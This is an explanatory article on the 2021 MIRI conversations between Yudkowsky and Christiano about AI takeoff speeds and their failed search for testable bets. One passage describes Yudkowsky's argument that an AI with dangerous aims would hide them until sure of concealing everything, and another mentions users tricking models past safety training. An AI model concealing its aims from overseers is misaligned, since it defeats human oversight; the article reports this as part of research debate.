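# Bets and testable forecasts between AI pessimists and prosaic alignment researchers

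## The two camps and what a bet between them would have to separate

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including systems far more capable than people. Its researchers disagree sharply about the odds of success. AI pessimists expect advanced AI built with anything like current methods to end in catastrophe by default. Prosaic alignment researchers assume that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's machine learning, and they look for ways to make such AI safe. Since 2021, people from both camps have tried to turn the disagreement into testable forecasts. The best-known result is a wager on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils.

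The foremost pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. In early September 2021, according to MIRI's summary, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him because the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no research idea that seemed likely to change that. His main opponent on the prosaic side was Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center. Much of their argument was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

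That argument went back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the AI revolution would unfold over decades, as industrialisation did. Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He was a gradualist only in relative terms, since he still put about a one in three chance on a fast takeoff, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten.

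### The conversations of autumn 2021

MIRI set up channels on the chat platform Discord and invited researchers from other organisations to argue there. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who soon afterwards worked at OpenAI, went first on 5 September 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. On 14 September Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) turned to *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky wrote a hostile section-by-section commentary on the essay, and the two then argued live until after midnight. They returned to the subject several times, joined by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their last exchange ended on 27 November.

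MIRI began publishing the logs that November under the title *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The last posts came out on 28 February 2022, as MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the next day, and a public question session followed on 2 March. The editors corrected only typos and a few muddled sentences, so the numbers in the transcripts appear as the two men typed them, many of them off the cuff.

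### Christiano's four-year doubling

People had used "slow" and "fast" takeoff loosely for years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano replaced the adjectives with a condition on gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year. He predicts that world output will double over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. These predictions concern only the order of the doublings.

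World output currently doubles about every 25 years, a growth rate of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years takes about 9% a year, doubling in four takes about 19%, and doubling in one takes 100%. So "slow" in Christiano's sense means that the economy grows several times faster than today's for years before it first doubles in a single year. Most people would not call that slow, and on Bostrom's scale it would probably count as moderate.

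Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the forecasting group AI Impacts, used historical estimates of world output to check how demanding the condition is. He looked for any period in which output doubled in *n* years without having already doubled in 4*n* years or fewer. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC with no earlier doubling that took 4,000 years or less, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, after what seems to have been a much slower era. He found no later cases, even during the industrial revolution. That is a good record for gradualism, although the estimates for prehistory are sparse and the two exceptions may well include one of the largest changes in how people live.

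Christiano's basic reason is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build and almost as useful. Before an AI that transforms the economy in a year, there should be a less capable one that transforms it in several. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point AI systems will double the research community's productivity, perhaps after a year of work, and the next two doublings might take six months and then three. If some system could improve itself to overwhelming strength in a day, a weaker system could have done it in a month, years earlier, and would have reached that strength first.

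Christiano's second reason is that large improvements are easier to make where few people have tried. He argued that progress can jump when a big laboratory enters a field previously left to individual programmers, and he explained the sudden success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo this way. In a crowded field, somebody has already made the easy improvements, so big jumps at the frontier are rarer. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent something like $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected trillions by the time AI became dangerous. A newcomer would then be competing with an entire industry. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

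### Yudkowsky's abrupt ending

Yudkowsky rejects the four-year doubling. He wrote that he is happy to argue that none will come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as one. In the scenario he considers most likely, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The "3 seconds" is an exaggeration, but he means the steady growth rate as a serious prediction and has several separate reasons for it.

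One is that inputs can change smoothly while outputs do not. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom sets off on average some number of further splittings. At 0.999 the reaction dies away and at 1.001 it grows without limit, although the two piles are nearly identical. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI has a threshold of this kind. He also thinks a new idea may be what carries a system over it, as a new idea got the Wright brothers' aeroplane off the ground when earlier machines did not fly at all. On this view nobody in 2021 knew how to build general AI, and nobody could say much about how far off it was or what the road would look like. (He does claim to know more about where the road ends than about the stretches in between.)

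Another reason, he argues, is that regulation and institutional inertia keep useful inventions out of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the remaining time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would add very little to world output. Self-driving cars could work for years before the law lets most people buy one. An AI strong enough to kill everyone would not need regulatory approval, so it could arrive before weaker systems had measurably affected economic growth.

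He adds that an AI with dangerous aims would have reason to hide them. It would wait if it could conceal only 95% of what it was doing, because it would expect to get caught, and it would act once it was sure of concealing everything. He also doubts that the decisive prototype will come from a crowded field. Inventors often succeed outside the areas that attract the most investment, he says, so trillions could flow into AI in general while the approach that produced the prototype received little funding.

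Yudkowsky relies most on the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce large gains in those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for usefulness and would find such a change early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the example still proves that a modest addition to a brain can bring new abilities in many domains at once.

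Both seem right about what they assert. The human case shows that such jumps are possible, but little about how often a well-funded industry would be caught unprepared by one. Alexander, judging the exchange for Astral Codex Ten, was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves less weight than Yudkowsky gives it.

### When, how abruptly, and whether anyone can align it

The doubling criterion is about abruptness, which tends to get confused with the questions of when powerful AI will arrive and whether people will be able to align it.

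Timing is a separate question, because the criterion has no date in it. Someone can accept it whether they expect powerful AI in five years or in fifty. The vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Christiano's essay claims that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that, measured from 2021, people who believe in slow takeoff mostly expect the big effects later. The two questions do affect each other. When Yudkowsky asked what would follow if the upheaval came in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said that a true upheaval by 2025 would mean his prediction had been wrong, because it assumed, among other things, years of mounting investment.

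The abruptness of takeoff depends on both its speed and its continuity, which a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats separately. Progress can be continuous and still very fast. The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled such a case. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI in his model goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. Christiano's prediction of a gradual takeoff therefore doesn't imply a comfortable few decades.

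Yudkowsky said explicitly that his conclusion about alignment would stand even if he lost the whole argument about takeoff. He imagined a language model persuasive enough to talk voters into open borders and more housing, which would double world output in four years without the model itself being dangerous. His comment on that scenario was "EVERYONE STILL DIES". Christiano's work on prosaic alignment doesn't depend on ruling out a fast takeoff either, since he gives one a chance of about a third. Two people could also agree on every date and growth rate and still disagree about whether the resulting systems would follow instructions.

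The questions are still related. Today, when users find a way to trick a language model into ignoring its safety training, developers can patch the next version. CeSIA points out that this cycle could continue through a slow takeoff, while in a fast one a system might become too powerful to modify before anyone had a fix. So evidence for a gradual takeoff gives some reason for hope, provided that lessons learned on weak systems carry over to strong ones, which pessimists doubt. A bet on how fast AI improves can change someone's view of alignment only to the extent that they accept this link, and Yudkowsky gives it little weight.

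### How a forecast earns credit

A standard way to work out how much any bet's result should count requires each side to state a probability in advance.

Suppose Ann gives a 60% chance that a robot will pass a certain driving test this year, and Ben gives it 15%. If the robot passes, the likelihood ratio is the probability Ann gave to a pass divided by the probability Ben gave to it, which is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. An onlooker who had thought their views equally credible should now favour Ann's by four to one. If the robot fails, which Ann gave a 40% chance and Ben 85%, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.40, or about 2.1, in Ben's favour.

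Forecasters often measure credit in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of two is worth one bit. Ann would gain two bits from a pass, and Ben a little over one from a failure. Because bits are logarithms, credit from successive forecasts can be added up, so long as each new probability takes the earlier results into account. One bit is weak evidence, while ten bits would be a ratio of about a thousand to one.

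If Ann and Ben had both said 30%, the ratio would be exactly one whatever the robot did, and the credit would be zero. The event might be dramatic, and both might feel vindicated, but an onlooker would learn nothing from it about which of them to trust. There would also be no odds at which both would welcome a bet for money. At 60% and 15%, they can both expect to profit from a bet at any odds between those figures.

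Yudkowsky thought the basic problem with betting against Christiano was that they would tend to make the same forecasts for the next few years. He wrote under the published transcript that he expected business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth all the way. Either view would lead them to extend current trends in the near term. Christiano suspected that they disagreed about the near future more than this suggests. He added that if they really did agree, Yudkowsky could not later point to events as a victory for his view.

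The two could also differ in how widely they spread probability over outcomes, which bears on what Yudkowsky means by calling AI progress hard to predict. Someone who thinks almost anything could happen has to give each outcome a lower probability, so they lose a little credit every time the trend continues and gain a lot when it breaks. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a "who knows" attitude ought to leave him surprised each time the boring thing happened.

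Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree widely on the probability of the four-year doubling, but a bet on it would be hard to settle fairly. Christiano could collect once the doubling happened, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, the proof would arrive together with the catastrophe, too late for him to collect. Christiano made this point when they discussed a similar bet on growth, telling him "you don't get to win until doom".

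## The 2021 search for a bet, and why most proposals failed

On 21 September 2021, a little over two weeks into the conversations that Ngo and Yudkowsky had opened, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on more or less anything. "I'm going to beat you on whatever thing you want to bet on," he wrote. Yudkowsky could pick a topic, a quantity or a yes-or-no question, and either of them could state a forecast for the other to bet against. Christiano suggested several subjects: the economic value of language models and coding models after two, five and ten years, their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), robotics, wages, the sizes of various industries, and how much computation a dollar buys. He was even willing to bet on what some third person would say in five years about how machine learning was going.

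Christiano explained his bravado the next day, when he, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject. Much of it came from frustration that Yudkowsky kept saying "people like Paul get surprised by reality", which Christiano thought was nonsense. He took it as a claim about track records. If his way of reasoning, which is mostly to find a trend and extend it, forecasts worse than Yudkowsky's, he thought Yudkowsky should be able to name a question on which it does.

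### A basket of benchmarks

Cotra made the most specific proposal. She suggested plotting how performance on each of a number of benchmarks rises with the size of the AI model, then betting on whether more than some agreed number of those trends would break upward within two or three years. She thought they could find somebody to do the work.

Any bet on Yudkowsky's view had to cover a basket of trends, because he never claimed to know which one would break. He said that in 2015 he could not have picked out Go as the one that would.

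Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose Yudkowsky gave any one benchmark a 20% chance of an upward break, and Christiano gave it 5%. On a single benchmark, a break would favour Yudkowsky by four to one. No break, the more likely result, would favour Christiano by only about 1.2 to one (0.95 / 0.80). If there were twenty benchmarks that broke independently of one another, Yudkowsky would give three or more breaks a chance of about 79%, and Christiano about 7.5%. Three or more would then favour Yudkowsky by about ten to one, and fewer would favour Christiano by about four and a half to one. Real benchmarks aren't independent, since one good idea can lift many scores at once, so the true gain would be smaller. But a modest disagreement about single trends can still be enough for a usable bet on many of them.

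Yudkowsky accepted this in principle, agreeing that the disagreement would be easier to see across a portfolio than on any one benchmark. But he was nervous about how Christiano would define a "break" and what probabilities the two of them would assign to it, and they never agreed on either.

The basket therefore can't be scored. The nearest thing to evidence is *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This looks like the kind of upward break Yudkowsky wanted to bet on, but Cotra's trends related performance to model size, and an index plotted over time can also speed up because companies are spending more.

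### Two forecasters and one trend line

Yudkowsky's main doubt about finding a bet was that he and Christiano each thought the present-day world looked just as his own view implied. Each therefore wanted the other to make some bold, peculiar forecast, and neither felt he had one. Yudkowsky imagined a negotiation in which he pointed out that AI was taking less and less time to get from human level to superhuman level, Christiano happily bet on the trend continuing, and Yudkowsky had to protest, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it".

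On 21 September, Yudkowsky forecast that the time between AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as he thought it had between chess and Go. Christiano was delighted and asked for a domain. He offered to predict how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school pupil to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest on which the two later bet. But Yudkowsky worried that somebody would collect the historical data on such gaps, and that he and Christiano would then both extrapolate the same trend.

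Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano, who expects smooth progress, ought to sell cheap insurance against jumps, just as someone who thought a stock market could never crash would sell cheap protection against a crash. Cotra replied that Christiano's view didn't imply this, because he trusts market prices more than Yudkowsky does and so would sell at the market price.

She also suggested using superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Yudkowsky tended to defer to them on the near future, while Christiano expected to beat them on most questions about machine learning. She proposed finding their forecasts and letting Christiano bet against them, with Yudkowsky taking the other side. Yudkowsky preferred this to the other proposals and said Christiano could earn credit from him that way. But Christiano didn't know whether superforecasters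 made public bets on such topics. Shulman pointed to an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the conversation moved on.

Another problem was that Yudkowsky expected AI developers to aim at benchmarks and hit them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it, so he was more confident that a measurable trend would continue than that the measure would keep its meaning. He would rather have bet on people's sense of how intelligent a system seems, which is harder to fool but also harder to measure, and therefore harder to bet on.

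This worry came close to being tested. On 22 September, while discussing possible successors to the language model GPT-3 with Shulman, Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if GPT-4 followed the expected benchmark curve and yet did not seem much smarter in conversation. Shulman replied that human impressions of whether a model makes sense had tracked the benchmarks well, and that he expected this to continue. Cotra had suggested betting on this question. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a bet would have been settled within eighteen months, and few people who used both models would have sided with Yudkowsky's guess. But he had hedged it so heavily that Shulman can't take much credit.

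Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky wanted to call a style of reasoning "garbage empirically", he ought to be willing to bet about something. If Yudkowsky named a future question where he expected that reasoning to fail, Christiano would either explain why it didn't apply or take the bet. If Yudkowsky could find no such question, he would have to stop claiming that experience supported his view.

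Yudkowsky partly conceded and restated his complaint as a report on his own attempts. He said that when he tried to reason in Christiano's style about past events, the method seemed to do badly, and he couldn't see why it implied one thing rather than another. This claim is weaker, since he may have been using the method wrongly. Christiano seems to have won this exchange, but their inability to find disagreements about the next few years is not an argument against Yudkowsky's view of how AI ends.

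Finding a bet also took effort that neither man much wanted to make. Christiano preferred to bet on numbers, because two people will probably disagree at least slightly on any given number. "I don't think I know numbers," Yudkowsky answered. He had decided that learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields just to prove his virtue as a forecaster was a poor use of his effort. Christiano called this fair, and admitted that a bet on numbers might only show who knew more about an industry and reveal little about whose method was deeper.

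### Fifty billion dollars, ten trillion dollars and a programmer's salary

When he and Paul Christiano had not found a bet, Yudkowsky proposed a looser comparison. They could work backwards from their very different pictures of the final days and ask whether each possible event seemed more like the "Paulverse" or the "Eliezerverse", as they called the two worlds. An event could then count for one side even if the other had not ruled it out.

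Christiano, Ngo and colleagues continued the discussion on 23 September and tried to find out what the disagreement depended on. Yudkowsky listed the premises he thought Christiano needed: that advanced AI takes $100 billion to build, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys large benefits. He doubted these, saying that some inventions take 20 or 200 people and that core research teams often stop getting better beyond about 50.

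He said that as spending on one model or project passed $50 billion, an onlooker should begin to weakly suspect that Christiano was right. He considered this only weak evidence because he could imagine reading such a headline years before the end. At $10 trillion the evidence would be strong. He put the likelihood ratio at "maybe something like 20x" in Christiano's favour, a little over four bits, unless he was overestimating how firmly Christiano predicted it. He put GPT-3's training cost at $12 million. Fifty billion dollars is about 4,000 times that, and $10 trillion is 200 times $50 billion.

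Whether spending has passed $50 billion depends on the wording, which changed during the conversations. On 21 September Yudkowsky spoke of spending on "particular AGI megaprojects". About a day later the wording was money "invested in a model". *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports planned capital spending that averages more than $180 billion per company. Not all of that is for AI, but if a company's whole AI build-out counts as a project, the largest have very probably passed $50 billion. If only the cost of a single model counts, outsiders can't judge, because developers seldom publish it and none has disclosed a figure like $50 billion.

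The $10 trillion sign has not appeared under any interpretation, since the four companies' combined spending plans come to about 7% of that amount. The two men also meant different things by the figure. Yudkowsky spoke of training one model, while Christiano's estimate of around $10 trillion covered the whole effort of making transformative AI, including chips, data centres and research. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Christiano had also written down his estimate after reading Yudkowsky's guess about what he would say. Both men found it hard to ignore the other's numbers, so they had started hiding figures behind Discord's spoiler tags.

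Both thresholds can only count in Christiano's favor. He never said when spending would reach $10 trillion, so he isn't wrong just because it hasn't. He did say that AI as a whole staying small would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he himself expected it to grow to absurd levels quite fast. It hasn't stayed small, which is some evidence for Christiano, although Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that a gigantic AI megaproject wouldn't shock him.

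Shulman made a related forecast that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that the chips would be worth what buyers paid for them. He noted that the chip maker Nvidia was already worth more than twice as much as Intel. He was right at least about growth. Fortune (2026) reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* that $89 billion of one quarter's revenue came from data centres. But Yudkowsky had replied that the forecast was fairly plausible on his view too, since the growth was arguably happening already and the chips might go into uses that hardly affect the rest of the economy. The forecast therefore gives little reason to favour Shulman's view over Yudkowsky's.

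The salary sign came from Cotra's question about whether good hardware and software researchers would come to earn $20 million a year. Yudkowsky said that the best and luckiest already did. Christiano meant ordinary salaries for ordinary, fairly good programmers, and he named one programmer's base pay as the test. The reasoning is that if AI research becomes the most valuable activity in the economy well before the end, companies will offer extremely high pay to anyone who can do it. As of late 2026, ordinary programmers' pay has come nowhere near that level. Christiano set no date for this sign, as with the $10 trillion, so it has not failed and remains open.

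### The Riemann Hypothesis before fast growth

Yudkowsky wanted signs that could favour him as well. He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof would make hardly any money, so it had no obvious place in Christiano's account of AI growing through the economy. Yudkowsky thought it could easily happen while economic growth was still ordinary. He hoped it might come a year or two before the end, in time for him to say "SEE!" to the people who had disagreed with him.

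Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might be above 90%. This finally looked like a suitable question for a bet. On those figures, a proof first would favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about 2.7 (0.90 / 0.33), and fast growth first would favour Christiano's by a factor of about 6.7 (0.67 / 0.10).

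Yudkowsky then explained that his confidence was mostly about fast growth not coming before the end of the world, and that he put the chance of the proof below 90%. He gave a machine proof before the end "maybe 65%" if the end was relatively far off, and 40% if it was about five years away. He reasoned that the faster things move, the less likely anyone is to get round to proving this one conjecture, or to announcing the proof.

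These figures can't be put in a ratio with Christiano's one in three because they are for a different event. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky gave 45% to a machine proof coming first, 5% to fast growth coming first, and 50% to the world ending before either. The proof would then come first in 90% of the cases where anyone is left to settle the bet, even though he gives it less than an even chance overall.

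He also had trouble with the growth condition, because he thought the world might one day reach 7% growth without much help from AI, and that it would be very hard to evaluate whether AI had "driven" the growth. Before betting at even 80%, he wanted Shulman or a superforecaster to estimate when growth would reach 7% if AI made little economic difference.

Christiano then said that a proof wouldn't surprise him very much, which made it a weaker sign. He said there was a fairly obvious way to build systems that do formal mathematics, and it seemed to be working reasonably well. He also said 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first.

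As of early October 2026, neither event has happened. World growth is still far below 7% a year, and nobody has announced a machine proof of the hypothesis. Machine mathematics has advanced considerably, however. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the collection includes a result on a zero-free region for the function the hypothesis concerns. Such a result rules out zeros in only part of the area where they might lie, which is far less than the hypothesis requires, and OpenAI cautioned that the papers without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. A proof before fast growth looks easier to imagine than it did in 2021. It would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but weaker evidence than the original figures imply, because Christiano had already said he would half expect it.

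### An idea worth more than four times the compute

A possible bet about single inventions excited both men. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute, the computation used to train a model. He was talking mainly about the future. As the field grew, smaller jumps would surprise him, and in a few years he would find even a fourfold jump very surprising. Yudkowsky thought this sounded like a bet he was extremely likely to win, and asked whether the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, would have counted.

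Christiano first guessed that it wouldn't. Then he looked at the original transformer paper and found that it easily did. By his reading, the transformer matched earlier systems with about a hundred times less compute on English-to-German translation and about ten times less on English-to-French. He conceded that this was evidence against his view. Yudkowsky suggested that someone check whether the claim was true, since surprising claims in papers are often false.

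On 21 September Christiano had cited a different comparison, in which transformers beat the older design they replaced by only about a factor of three at language modelling. So the same invention could be worth three times the compute or a hundred times, depending on the task and how much people had tuned the older system. The outcome of a bet with a threshold of four would depend entirely on which comparison the two sides chose.

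Christiano and Yudkowsky did make some progress on definitions. Christiano said an innovation was an idea that took little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a hundred start-ups had $10 billion between them and one, costing $100 million, found an idea that made training ten times more efficient. Christiano said it would, but that the comparison should be with the best of the other 99 start-ups at the time, not with an older system.

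He also gave rough numbers for how the jumps should shrink. He thought the largest gains in machine translation were already below a factor of ten and falling. He expected other fields to reach that point by the time they were as crowded, and the factor to be below two for tasks that could transform the economy. If teams of 10 or 20 people were still improving on the previous best a hundredfold as transformative AI approached, the world would be very different from the one he expected.

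General figures on efficiency cannot show whether that has happened. The measurements Shulman cited in 2021 showed the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halving about every 16 months. Over two years that gives a factor of about 2.8, so a model with ten times GPT-3's budget would have nearly thirty times its effective compute. Such averages combine hundreds of changes, so a fast average could result from either steady small improvements or occasional big jumps. Settling the question would require comparing a new method with its best contemporary rival at equal compute, and Yudkowsky predicted that hardly anyone would publish such comparisons for expensive models.

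### The old best translation for a tenth of the compute

They tried to make the innovation sign exact by applying it to translation. Christiano said that if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, by a factor of ten in compute on translation in the following year, it would be "a significant strike against Paul". They discussed whether to measure this by checking if the new method could reach the old best result with a tenth of the compute, or if the old method would still fall short with ten times more.

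Christiano preferred the first version, which he found more surprising. It also wouldn't require anyone to train a huge, outdated model just to settle the bet. Yudkowsky expected the second to happen more often, because he thinks methods eventually stop improving no matter how much compute they get. He also said that papers claim the first kind of result all the time, though usually against a two-year-old record. Christiano didn't find those claims plausible on problems people care about.

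To test the wording, Yudkowsky proposed a hypothetical case set in 2023. DeepMind releases a translator that is about as good as a human, with a graph showing that it beats the previous best with one-twelfth of the compute. A sceptic then notices that the older system in the graph was a year out of date and lacked a recent improvement. To decide whether this counted, Christiano said he would want to know how good Google's own translator was at the time, and whether the advantage appeared only in long texts that nobody was paying to translate. He would accept real-time chat with a contractor in Indonesia as a task people cared about, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the factor of ten would be much harder to measure there.

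This sign cannot be judged in late 2026. The year Christiano had in mind is long past, and Google merged the two laboratories in 2023. Translation has largely become one of many tasks that general language models do, so it has no separate training budget to compare. Machine translation is far better than in 2021, but that is consistent with both views, and only that comparison would have distinguished them.

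On 3 November, later in the series that Ngo and Yudkowsky had begun, Yudkowsky suggested that the game-playing system EfficientZero might falsify Christiano's view.

### Signs that were too late or too vague

Shulman suggested that another sign in favor of Yudkowsky's view would be huge kinks in the curves that track a model's error as it learns automated programming or problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest. The kinks would have to come from a single local discovery with a much larger effect than the transformer's, not from extra spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view, but he expected them mainly near the end, not specifically in the next three years. Programming and mathematics scores have improved since then, but this doesn't settle the question because the test depends on what caused the improvement.

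They had the same difficulty with the design of future models. Yudkowsky predicted that GPT-6 or something like it would differ from GPT-3 by at least one major change in architecture, and offered to rate possible changes as large or small. Christiano described a few, and Yudkowsky called several of them large. Some already existed. Christiano concluded that by this standard the field was making big changes more than once a year, so the two couldn't be disagreeing about how often such changes happened. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but even a full description of its design would not help much to settle the prediction unless they agreed on what counts as a major change.

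Christiano's own list of things that would worry him was no easier to use. It included AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving AI stayed small. That combination hasn't appeared, because investment is plainly not small. More generally, he would worry about a big mismatch between what AI seems technically able to do and what it actually does, though he warned that this would take a lot of work to pin down. Without an agreed measure, this sign can't be judged either. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could now point to AI doing research mathematics while the world economy grows at an ordinary rate, and someone on Christiano's side could point to the large investment in AI.

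Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, thought the search might be hopeless in principle. As he understood Yudkowsky, a capacity for general thought jumps from absent to at least human level, and the two sides predict basically the same things until then, so no bet could be settled before that jump. A reader commenting on the transcript replied that this goes too far, because Yudkowsky does expect somewhat more upward breaks in trends along the way, even in narrow AI. The reader seems to be right, since Cotra's basket could not have been a bet without that expectation. But the expectation is weak, and testing it required many trends and an agreed definition of a break.

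Yudkowsky's fallback was to give up on bets, talk about where AI was going over the next three years, and have somebody review the conversation afterwards. If one participant gave the other's forecast a thumbs-up, its success would not count in favor of either one's view. Cotra suggested a spreadsheet, which would be easier to score. Yudkowsky thought a spreadsheet would be too much work and would never happen, and that they could pay someone to turn the chat into one later.

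## AlphaGo and EfficientZero: results argued over after the fact

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on few forecasts, so they spent much of their time arguing about results that were already known. Their oldest dispute was about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view of progress, but Christiano said it hadn't surprised him much.

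AlphaGo added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search, a method Go programs had used since 2006 that judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. According to the blog post *go google go* (2016), DeepMind trained networks to estimate the chance of winning from a given position and to choose which moves to try in those games. Before AlphaGo, top professionals could beat the best programs even after giving them a three-stone head start, according to a short history from the University of Alberta. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games in 2015, and then Lee 4–1.

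### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo on 21 September 2021, Christiano compared it with the earlier trend in Go programs. He measured strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start. By his figures, programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached a good amateur level by 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which is close to the trend, and one of those stones came from using more computation during play. The best humans were only another stone or two ahead, and more computation could cover that distance, so Christiano thought AlphaGo had beaten them only slightly ahead of the trend.

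Yudkowsky suspected that someone had found a measure in hindsight that made the result seem predictable. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. To him, the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings gives each player's odds of winning. Christiano answered that by "stone" he already meant a fixed Elo difference, and that his graph of Go progress dated from before AlphaGo.

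Christiano first said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, was about five years ahead of schedule, but after working through the Elo figures, his final guess was about ten. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. That is 16 years of progress at the old rate in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and noted that testing a program against versions of itself exaggerates gaps at the top.

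Christiano attributed the jump to the lack of earlier investment in computer Go, but he gave this explanation five years after the match. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had noted in 2014 that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. They did it in two years. Someone who had also foreseen DeepMind's investment could have made a better forecast, but Christiano would need a forecast from the time to claim credit for that.

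Yudkowsky's account has a similar weakness. He recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee, and that he hadn't disagreed. A reader found that forecasters on Good Judgment Open had put the chance at 65% the day before the first game, and those on Metaculus had put it at 64%. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone on those sites, and pointed to a comment by one of them. He may be right, but the Fan Hui result was already public before the match, and much of the surprise had come with that announcement in January.

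### EfficientZero and the shrinking jump

On 3 November 2021 the two men argued about a new result: a program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames per game, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky wrote that this, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". DeepMind's program MuZero had used 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many, although it seemed to have reached higher scores. Yudkowsky considered this the line of research closest to general AI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

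The EfficientZero paper reported average and median scores, measured against human players, that were 170% and 180% above the previous best, or 2.7 and 2.8 times as high. Yudkowsky thought these ratios meant little. He wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to match EfficientZero's scores, which would compare the methods' sample efficiency, or how much a program learns from a given amount of experience. Shah warned that this would be hard to measure because Atari programs often stop improving however long they train.

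Nobody had measured how many frames a version of MuZero that reuses old frames would need. Yudkowsky emailed the paper's first author, who answered that the necessary runs would take too much time and computing. The independent writer Gwern extended a line on one of the paper's graphs and guessed that this version would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. If that guess was right, the apparent factor of 2,000 was really about four.

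Christiano had several objections, which he and Yudkowsky debated the next day. He first objected to the comparison with MuZero, because its designers hadn't aimed at learning from few frames and it didn't hold the record on this test. SPR, a program from a smaller academic group, held the record at the end of 2020. SPR made richer predictions of what would happen next in a game, while MuZero was better at using its predictions to plan. EfficientZero did both. Christiano thought that just combining the two existing methods would have beaten the record by a good margin, which suggested that few people had tried hard to beat it.

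He then looked at earlier progress. He guessed that MuZero was about twice as efficient as the best method a year earlier, which was perhaps four times as efficient as the best one a year before that. Another fourfold gain would fit that pattern. If SPR was better than MuZero, the twofold gain was actually larger and the latest gain was less than fourfold. Still, he suspected that Gwern's estimate was too low, and he allowed that the result might be somewhat surprising.

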